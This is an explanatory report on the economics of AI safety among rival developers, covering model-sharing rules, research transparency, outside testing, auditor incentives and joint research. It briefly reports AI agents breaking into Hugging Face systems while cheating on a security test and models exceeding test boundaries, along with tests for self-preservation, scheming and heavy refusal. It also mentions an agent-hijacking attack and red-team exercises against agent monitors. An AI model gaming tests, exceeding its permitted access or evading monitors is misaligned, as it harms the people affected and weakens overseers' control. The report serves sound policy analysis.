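The rule stops A from building the tool in the second row but not in the third, where sales exceed the 50 needed to make it profitable. Real developers may be closer to the third row, given the demand for Claude Code. The proposal acknowledges that coding revenue would remain a strong reason to build better models.

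The fee is hard for the regulator to set. A very high fee would deter B from buying access and preserve A's lead. A moderate fee would make access affordable for B, but it would also give A a financial reason to keep building, as in the last row. The rule slows development most when the fee is low, but a low fee also helps laggards most.

A developer that saved money on coding tools would not necessarily spend it on safety. Suppose A could use the 60 to collect scientific data worth 75 to A, or to do safety research worth 50 to A and 100 to everyone else. The safety research has twice the total benefit, but A would choose the data. The author also expects developers to spend the savings on other ways to gain an advantage. Safety could still benefit from slower progress, as it does in Gan's model of the race, even if developers don't spend a larger share on it.

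The rule's early help to laggards could be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races between states and finds that a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A rule that helped such a laggard catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology.

Sharing would also show developers how strong their rivals' internal models are. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a formal model of military races and finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. A developer that finds itself far ahead may feel able to spend more time on safety, while two that discover they are nearly level may both cut corners. A rule requiring developers to share the best tools would probably leave them nearly level more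 often.

Developers could also comply in name only, by serving rivals a slower or weaker version of an internal model or withholding the software that lets it run experiments. An inspector could send the same tasks through the staff's and the rivals' connections and compare the results. That would catch a weaker model, but the inspector would also have to check speed, limits on use and the tools around the model. The law would also have to define internal use, because a developer might claim that a model its researchers use every day is still being tested.

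Current contract terms would also have to change. Anthropic's ban on building competing products forbids much of what DeepMind does in the example. A narrower ban could let rivals use a model to write code and plan experiments, but not to train another model on its answers. This ban would be hard to enforce, since a coding model can also write training examples and grade another model's work.

According to the proposal, outside testing would also improve safety. It cites a 2026 security incident that involved an internal OpenAI model and took place at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If rivals' safety teams had been able to use that model, they might have found its faults earlier. However, a right to use a model for research doesn't automatically include a version without safeguards, enough requests for a thorough test or permission to publish the results. Independent testers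 would benefit only if the rule covered them as well as rival developers. Wider access to unfinished models would also create more opportunities for theft and misuse.

The case for internal model transparency is an informal argument, and no developer has tried such transparency. OpenAI's loss of access to Claude in the August 2025 dispute may offer a test in reverse. If the argument is right, the loss should have given OpenAI a stronger reason to spend on its own coding tools. Researchers could look for a rise in that spending if OpenAI published figures from before and after August 2025, but the growing market for coding tools would also have encouraged it.

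### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes giving access to much more than finished models. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, recommends "total research transparency", under which nearly all the algorithms, code and documents from frontier AI research would be public immediately.

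The models' weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) and much of their training data would stay inside guarded data centres. Almost everything else could leave, but only through a channel limited to about one megabyte a second, and a copy of everything sent would be made public. Copying out a two-terabyte model would take 23 days even if nobody else used the channel. Anyone could buy compute inside the data centres and experiment on the latest models, including versions still in training. Independent safety researchers would therefore have much of the access that otherwise requires a job at a frontier developer.

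The plan applies the argument about shared tools to research methods. A company has less reason to pay for a better algorithm if its competitors can use it at once. For example, many researchers want models to keep reasoning in words, which makes them easier to monitor, but each company fears that a rival will gain an advantage by switching to a form of reasoning that people cannot read. Under total research transparency, each company could see whether anyone was trying to switch, and none could keep the advantage for itself. Companies would still compete on data, compute and service to customers.

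Total research transparency could support safety spending more directly than sharing models would. If developers agreed to accept a safety tax, for example by using a less capable but more easily monitored type of model, outsiders could check the records to see whether they had complied. Each developer would then have less reason to fear that its rivals were secretly spending less on safety. But a company that had to publish its results might avoid useful tests that would make its models look bad. The plan acknowledges this risk and calls it "safety theater".

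Internal model transparency would be easier to introduce. It could start as a law in one country, and inspectors would only need to check whether rivals could use the same models as a developer's staff. Total research transparency would require detailed monitoring of data centres and, in the AI Futures Project's design, an agreement between two rival governments. But it would reveal dangerous methods before they produced a finished model. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member who works on outside auditing writes that anything less would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.

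Secret projects would benefit from published algorithms. The plan gives very rough estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 percent if auditors filtered what left the data centres, and 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside. The people who made these estimates say they are not security experts. They consider poor regulation a greater danger than secret projects, and their preference for openness depends on that judgement.

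Moderate openness may also be worse than very little. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports a result for a two-firm race like the one Fudenberg and Koh model. If the firms trust each other to an intermediate degree, learning somewhat sooner that a rival has stopped can make each prefer to wait for the other to stop first, so both may keep racing. Stopping early becomes stable again only when each firm can learn quickly enough that the other has stopped.

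Rivals that can see all of each other's research may still disagree about what to do. In the *AI 2040* scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job, and companies around the world notice at once. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding whether to allow such work. Without one, publishing a discovery could give every developer a reason to pursue it.

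### Access in return for restraint

Internal model transparency lets a laggard use the leader's tools and keep racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard receives technology only if it leaves the race. Under the promise in OpenAI's charter, the developer that stops racing instead gives help to the other.

Their model has two players, a leader and a laggard, which they describe as states. In each period, either can pay for research that may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits and might also be the breakthrough to transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a large, lasting advantage. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either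 breaks the deal, both resume racing.

In one worked example, the leader has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The bargain would therefore last 25 periods on average. It would halve the expected losses from accidents, because only one player would be doing research. Whether both players accept depends on how many discoveries ahead the leader is.

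| Gap in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses, because it could still win | Accepts | Race |
| 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Accepts | Refuses, because it is likely to win anyway | Race |

When the stakes of the final breakthrough are high and the ordinary benefits of research are moderate, the gap must therefore be neither too small nor too large. If the ordinary benefits are low, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, since a laggard that far behind has little reason to continue. If they are very high, no gap does. Lower stakes can also prevent a deal. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's cost from 4 to 1 in the worked case, the leader refused a deal at every gap because it had less to fear from a race.

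The leader could offer money instead of technology, but payments can fail. A laggard that takes money and does no research eventually falls too far behind to threaten the leader, which can then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it reaches that point. The leader foresees that in turn and stops paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until neither side has a reason to make the deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to return to the race.

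Stafford and Trager mention API access as another form of compensation. It would probably work more like money than like shared knowledge, because a laggard that loses access keeps little of what it was using. A permanent copy of an older model would better preserve the laggard's threat, but it would be harder to protect from theft, and the leader could not take it back if the laggard misused it.

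A law requiring internal model transparency could make this bargain harder to reach. If laggards already had a right to access the leader's best model, the leader would have less to offer them in exchange for stopping. Sharing could also narrow the gap until the laggards preferred to race. The few months that usually separate American frontier developers may already be too small to prevent this, although the theoretical model provides no way to convert months into discoveries.

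The model also leaves out spending on safety, and the bargain does not guarantee more of it. Stafford and Trager expect the bargain to reduce the pressure to cut corners because the leader no longer has a competitor. The laggard would also receive technology that the leader had already tested. But a leader with no competitor could use its freedom to earn more from customers, unless the deal required it to spend some of the gain on safety.

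Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many observers expected in the early 1960s. However, some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. One also finds that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Alliances and security guarantees also discouraged countries from building weapons, so the treaty's record cannot show how much the exchange of technology achieved by itself.

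A bargain among AI developers would also need more than two members. If one laggard agreed to stop while three others kept racing, the leader would have given away technology and would still have to hurry. The remaining developers might benefit from having one fewer competitor. A deal that included every developer would solve that problem, but it would look much like an agreement not to compete, which competition law may forbid.

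## Buying safety testing and safety tools from others

Developers buy both safety products and safety tests. Safety products make a system safer, such as software that monitors a model for signs of misbehaviour or a collection of examples for safety training. Safety tests show other people, such as customers, regulators or the developer's own board, how safe the system is. A developer wants a monitoring tool to work, because a faulty one wastes money, but it may be content with a weak test as long as its model passes.

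Some contracts mix safety testing with safety tools. In November 2026 OpenAI named four independent assessors, including Goodfire, which makes tools for examining what happens inside a model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who want to find and fix faults during training. Its work is therefore closer to a product than a test, even though OpenAI announced it as an independent assessment.

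### Suppliers and who pays them

| Supplier | Examples | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | OpenAI and Anthropic, which tested each other's models in 2025 | Neither announced a fee |
| Companies | Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture | Usually the developer |
| Nonprofits | METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks | Donors, and sometimes the developer |
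| State institutes | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers |

Developers often use several suppliers for one model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with both state institutes and with the specialists METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay every outside tester, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on the result, but that it reviews and approves what testers publish.

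Outside testers can find faults that the developer has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for taking control of the AI agent itself, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI got expertise in both computer security and AI agents without employing the team.

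Specialists can also reuse what they learn. METR lists a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. It also lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October with someone from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

Some safety tests are too expensive for most outsiders to run. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain them to help with biological or computer attacks. Few organisations besides the large developers have the equipment to test this, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review its methods. It changed the experiment in response to their comments.

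Outside testing can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a security test. The testers were using special configurations, some with weaker safeguards. METR has had its own security problems, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, although it believes nobody reached sensitive information. Developers therefore have some legitimate reasons to limit what testers can use, along with less legitimate ones.

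### A supply chain with safety spending at both ends

Tsoy's supply-chain model, mentioned earlier, shows how much safety an ordinary market might pay for. In its example, competing travel agencies use one provider's language model as a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such errors by collecting data and giving the model more safety training.

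They make their decisions in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

Each firm's cost per unit sold is

a + b/n^β.

Here n is the amount of useful safety data behind the firm's version of the model. The number a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b sets how expensive the avoidable errors are, and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. Suppose a is $2, b is $10 and β is 0.5. With 100 units of data, avoidable errors cost $1 per sale and the total is $3. With 400 units, they cost 50 cents per sale. Each further halving of that cost takes four times as much data, so safety gets more expensive to improve.

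The provider's data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own, because it is more general. In the model, a firm's total data is n = k + u^ρ, where k is the firm's own data, u is the provider's and ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 2,500 units from the provider count as 50 of the firm's own. The next table shows what happens if each firm would choose a total of 100.

| Provider's data | What it is worth to each firm | What each firm adds | Total safety data |
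|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Until the provider reaches 10,000 units, its extra work saves the firms money but doesn't make their products safer, because each firm cuts its own work by the same amount. A large increase in a provider's safety spending may therefore change only who does the work. The products get safer once the provider does more than the firms would have wanted on their own.

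The provider may do too little safety work because it has to share the benefit with the firms. Suppose a piece of work would cost the provider 24 and save each of four firms 10, or 40 in total. If the provider and each firm split the saving evenly when they bargain, the provider collects only 20 and doesn't do the work. The firms would pay 7 each to have it done, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided. With a fifth firm, the provider would collect 25 and go ahead. In Tsoy's model, while the firms still add safety work of their own, the provider always does less than would maximise the industry's profit. Once the provider does all the work, it may do too little or too much.

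The form of the fee also affects safety investment. A per-token charge makes each sale more expensive for the firms, so they use the model less and the provider earns less from improving it. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more in safety when it charges for usage at cost and adds a fixed subscription.

Competing firms, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Fewer errors lower a firm's costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals. Suppose a safety measure costs an agency 8, saves it 5 in errors and brings in 6 of profit that a competitor would otherwise have earned. The agency gains 3, but the industry as a whole loses 3 because the 6 only moved from one agency to another.

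With β at 0.5 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that two competing firms would each want 21 percent more safety data than the level that maximises industry profit. Five firms would each want 76 percent more than that level for a five-firm industry. But each of the five would want about 22 percent less than each of the two, because competition leaves them with less profit to protect. More competition can therefore reduce each firm's safety spending even as that spending rises relative to what is best for the industry. The main calculations leave out the harm that errors do to customers, so spending that is excessive for the industry may still be too low for the public.

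In this model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms can raise total safety and never reduces it, although a very strict one may lead firms to stop using the provider's AI or the provider to leave the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak safety rule can leave a product less safe than no rule would, if it applies only to the specialist who adapts a general-purpose AI for a particular use. In that paper's model, the AI's maker and the specialist first agree how to divide the revenue. The maker then sets the AI's initial safety and performance, and the specialist adapts it.

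A minimum safety standard for the specialist can make a product less safe, as a hypothetical case shows. Without a rule, the maker provides 5 units of safety and the specialist adds 4, for a total of 9. The government then requires the specialist to bring the total to at least 7. The maker can now provide only 1 unit, because the law makes the specialist add the other 6. The product meets the standard, but its safety has fallen from 9 to 7. Without the law, the maker would not have risked providing so little, because the specialist might not have made up the difference.

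Tsoy attributes the disagreement to simpler assumptions in the earlier model, which has a single specialist and doesn't model competition directly. Nobody has tested either model against data from real AI companies. A regulator that doesn't know which model is more accurate could reduce the risk by setting standards for both the maker and the companies that adapt its AI.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as offensive language and bad advice, which become less frequent as training data grows. It excludes catastrophes such as an AI system escaping human control, and a provider could not use a travel agency's profits to decide how much to spend on preventing them. The analysis of regulation also assumes that an auditor can measure safety accurately and that the government can enforce the standard perfectly. For frontier models, reliable auditing is harder to achieve than enforcement.

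### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, but neither gave the other access to its internal models or training records. The companies published the results on August 27, the same month that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind.

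*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests. Overall, OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. The weaknesses were mostly in misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with harmful requests, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

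OpenAI tested whether Claude followed its developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards, made up facts, or schemed. Claude did well on the instruction tests but resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini. In the tests for made-up facts, it refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. This limited its errors, but it might have answered many of those questions correctly.

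A rival has the skill to run these tests and doesn't depend on the tested company for income, but it has other reasons to distort the results. It could exaggerate a competitor's faults to win customers, or understate them because the competitor is about to publish a report in return. Anthropic's finding that o3 did as well as Claude or better is some evidence against exaggeration. Comparisons between the two companies' models are weaker evidence, because each developer built its tests while working on its own models and may already have corrected the faults those tests reveal.

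The tests also came too late to affect the models' release. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the reports appeared, and said it was much better in some areas where the older models had done badly. Both companies called the exercise a pilot, but neither appears to have published a second round. Running one would cost little compared with their research budgets, so the obstacles are probably commercial and legal. A later section covers the legality of joint testing.

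### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Amodei's main argument was that any agreement to slow AI development needs someone who can verify that companies comply.

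Two months earlier, AI agents run by OpenAI had broken into systems at Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. A model can pass its tests before release and still cause harm while its developer uses it privately, and an outside evaluator could not see that harm.

Other executives responded quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that employee-like access was a great idea and that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Musk said he agreed with Amodei. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the responsibility lies with each company, which should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe.

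The White House accord that followed on September 29 is less demanding. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control: safeguards within the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Its summary does not mention employee-like access. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

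Anthropic and OpenAI have since started their programmes on different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's arrangement, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes much of OpenAI's.

| Evaluator and developer | Task | Staff and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | No veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions |
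| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report | Not announced | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Not announced | After redaction of confidential information |
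| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned | Nothing about models used only inside the company |

METR's staff at Anthropic have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally protected documents or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. METR keeps this team separate, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team learns.

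OpenAI's arrangement is much narrower than Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

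An evaluation can also fail because the evaluators run out of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong, overconfident or incomplete. More access would not have solved this without more people or better tools.

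Some of the money for more people may come from Anthropic's agreement with Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, which is substantial compared with the roughly $360 million of research compute that, by the earlier estimate, it used for safety in six months. It is unknown whether the money will add to Anthropic's own safety work or replace some of it. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, but a busy manager could still leave a test to Accenture that Anthropic would otherwise have run.

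Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks. These supervisors know more about a bank than any outside analyst, and METR should likewise know more about Anthropic. But Anthropic can choose its evaluator and end the evaluator's access after an unwelcome report, which a bank can't do with its supervisor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal law, which could remove that weakness if the law also specified who appoints them.

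### Why a tester may be lenient

A testing firm that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to report favourably. Suppose the firm expects to earn 100 from the developer over several years, and a critical report would give it a 50 percent chance of losing the account. An honest critical report would then cost the firm 50 on average. If a false favourable report has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the firm 200 in fines and lost reputation, the false report would cost it 20 on average. The firm makes more money by being lenient, even if the developer never asks it to.

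*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a test of a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the readings to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

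The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting the factory choose, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent technicians went back to the factories and repeated about a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

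Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a failing factory as passing. Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varied among factories), with the largest reductions at the worst polluters.

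Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one. Their behaviour therefore depended on who hired and checked them, not just on dishonest firms crowding out honest ones. The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot fully separate their effects.

This is the strongest evidence on the question, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random and took their own measurements. But the truth was easy to measure there, because a technician can put a probe in a chimney. Nobody has a comparable instrument for the chance that an AI model will deceive its developer. A second evaluator could repeat some tests on the same version of the model, which would catch invented or careless results but not a fault that both evaluators failed to look for. The Gujarat regulator could also penalise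 factories that broke the limits, whereas nobody can enforce the White House accord.

AI developers have adopted very little of the Gujarat design. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture had already formed a joint business group in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

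Anthropic has itself proposed stricter rules for the industry. In a framework for regulation, it recommends that developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a system of ratings and assignments keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, The Decoder reports. It also thinks a common fund or the government should eventually pay for evaluations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. This would be fairly close to the Gujarat system. Until a law requires this approach, Anthropic is trying several arrangements, including one in which METR uses its own money.

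A nonprofit that refuses payment can still depend on the developer, because it can't test models without access to them. At the top of its public summary, METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary. If METR feared losing early access to the next model, it could have the same reason as a paid auditor to soften its conclusions. The long contracts suggested earlier for a company that does only safety work would help here too.

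### Quality that a contract leaves out

An honest tester can still do poor work, because a contract cannot describe everything that makes a test good. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with prisons as their main example. A government can specify the number of cells and meals more easily than how a guard should handle a tense situation. A private contractor can hire less experienced guards and keep the money it saves, while prisoners and the public are harmed.

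In their model, whoever runs the service can look for ways to improve quality and ways to cut costs, though the cuts also somewhat reduce quality. A contractor can make the cuts without permission and keeps all the savings. For an improvement, it has to negotiate a higher price, and it gets about half the value. A public employee needs the government's approval for either kind of change and gets a smaller share of the gain, since the government could carry out the idea without them.

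Suppose a testing firm can replace an expert's open-ended search with an automated checklist, which saves the firm 10 but lowers the value of the test by 30. A firm on a fixed fee would make the change if its contract allowed it, but a public institute would refuse. Now suppose that inventing a better test costs 15 and is worth 40. The firm would do the work because it can expect to negotiate a payment of 20, but a public employee who could expect only a quarter of the value, or 10, would not.

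The theory therefore favours public testing where shortcuts do serious damage and private testing where new ideas matter most. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, so the theory doesn't settle who should do the testing. One sensible division would leave routine tests to companies and give open-ended investigations to public institutes or to nonprofits that don't profit from cutting corners. A public institute would need to offer salaries and freedom that attract inventive people, which governments often find difficult.

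The buyer in the 1997 model wants good quality but struggles to specify it. AI testing has the further problem that the buyer may not want good quality. A developer that mainly wants a certificate to show customers may prefer the checklist, because it is cheaper and less likely to find problems. A common fund would help here too, because the buyer would then be someone who wants to know about any problems.

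### What customers will not pay for

Commercial safety products avoid many of these difficulties. A bank that uses an AI model to handle customers' accounts will pay for a tool that stops the model from leaking their data, and it will notice if the tool fails. The tool's maker can use the revenue to improve it, without grants or regulation. Investors see value in such work. According to a news report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. METR's $71 million in commitments was far smaller, though large for a nonprofit.

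Amodei argues that market pressure can improve safety throughout the industry. He says that when people choose to work at Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down why, those companies become interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible, but it is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and such pressure works best for practices that recruits and customers can see.

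The bank has much less reason to pay for a tool that stops the model from helping a stranger attack a hospital. The attack would harm the hospital's patients, and the bank's customers might never hear which model the attacker used. In Tsoy's formula, b includes only the costs that reach the firm, so a fine for harm to outsiders would raise it. If fines quadrupled b, firms in the example where β is 0.5 would want about 2.5 times as much safety data, and avoidable errors would fall by 37 percent.

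Fines work less well for a catastrophe, which could bankrupt the developer before it paid. Safety products for extreme risks therefore have few natural customers other than developers, governments and charities. Some tools will address both ordinary and extreme risks. Software that records an AI agent's actions can protect a bank from fraud and also help investigators trace an escape from a developer's control. Companies will supply such tools more readily than ones that address only extreme risks.

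### A shared supplier and a shared blind spot

If many developers buy the same tool, a fault in it can quickly affect all of them. On July 19, 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that watched customers' computers for signs of attack. The update made Windows computers crash, often repeatedly. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

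In an analysis published the following month, CrowdStrike traced the failure to a gap in its testing. One part of the software expected 21 pieces of information, but another supplied only 20. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the last piece. The July update was the first to look for a specific value there, so the software tried to read information that did not exist. Thousands of organisations had bought protection from CrowdStrike, and their own precautions made little difference because they all relied on its tests.

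A shared tester can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether a disaster takes one faulty model or many. Suppose five developers' models all contain the same dangerous fault, and each tester has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If every developer uses a different tester and the testers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one faulty model gets through is 41 percent, but the chance that all five do is only 0.001 percent. If all five developers use the same tester, both chances are 10 percent.

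A single tester is safer if one faulty AI model is enough to cause a catastrophe, as Jensen and colleagues assume in the main version of their model. Separate testers are safer if society can contain one dangerous AI model but not five at once, for example because defenders need sound models from the other developers. The usual advice to diversify suppliers assumes the second case and may be wrong for the most extreme risks.

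Using two testers for each model is better in both cases. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss the fault is 1 percent, and the chance that both miss it in at least one of the five models is about 5 percent. But independence is hard to secure. Two firms that run the same public tests will miss the same things, and so may two that rely on the same AI model to read the evidence. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had AI agents do much of their reading. A second tester would add more if it had to use different methods and a different developer's model for its analysis.

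## Sharing safety research among competitors

Developers can share safety work as well as sell it, by publishing methods, passing on warnings privately or funding research together. Sharing avoids duplicated work. If two developers would each spend the same amount on the same tool for detecting deception, building it once frees half the money for another problem. But sharing also encourages free riding, and if each developer waits for the other to build the tool, it doesn't get built.

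Nobody has measured which effect is larger among AI developers. The evidence comes from economic models of joint research, from agreements among chipmakers and carmakers, and from the little that AI developers have disclosed about their cooperation.

### When joint decisions raise research spending

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, model two firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete for the same customers. The more they sell in total (Q), the lower the price:

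price = a − bQ.

Research lowers the cost of making each unit. Firm 1's cost per unit is

c − x₁ − βx₂,

where c is the cost before any research, x₁ is the firm's own research and x₂ is its rival's. The spillover, β, runs from 0 (none of the benefit reaches the other firm) to 1 (all of it does). (It has nothing to do with the β in the earlier models.) A firm pays γx²/2 for x units of research, so each further unit costs more than the last. For an AI developer, c could include the refunds, repairs and lawsuits that follow a model's mistakes, and x would be the safety research that prevents them.

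If each firm sets its own research budget, each does

x = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose the research that maximises their joint profit, but still compete for customers afterwards, each does

x = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

The table gives both results when a − c is 10, b is 1 and γ is 2.

| Spillover β | Who decides | Research per firm | Spending per firm | Fall in each firm's cost per unit |
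|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Each firm separately | 2.63 | 6.93 | 3.16 |
| 0.2 | Both together | 1.59 | 2.52 | 1.90 |
| 0.8 | Each firm separately | 1.75 | 3.08 | 3.16 |
| 0.8 | Both together | 3.13 | 9.77 | 5.63 |

When the two firms set their research spending together, they spend almost two thirds less if the spillover is low and more than three times as much if it is high. The effect changes direction when the spillover, β, is exactly one half, because a unit of research by one firm changes the other's sales by (2β − 1)/3b. If β is below one half, this change is negative because the research mostly helps the first firm take customers from the second, so firms that care about their joint profit do less research. Above one half, each firm's research helps the other on balance, so they do more.

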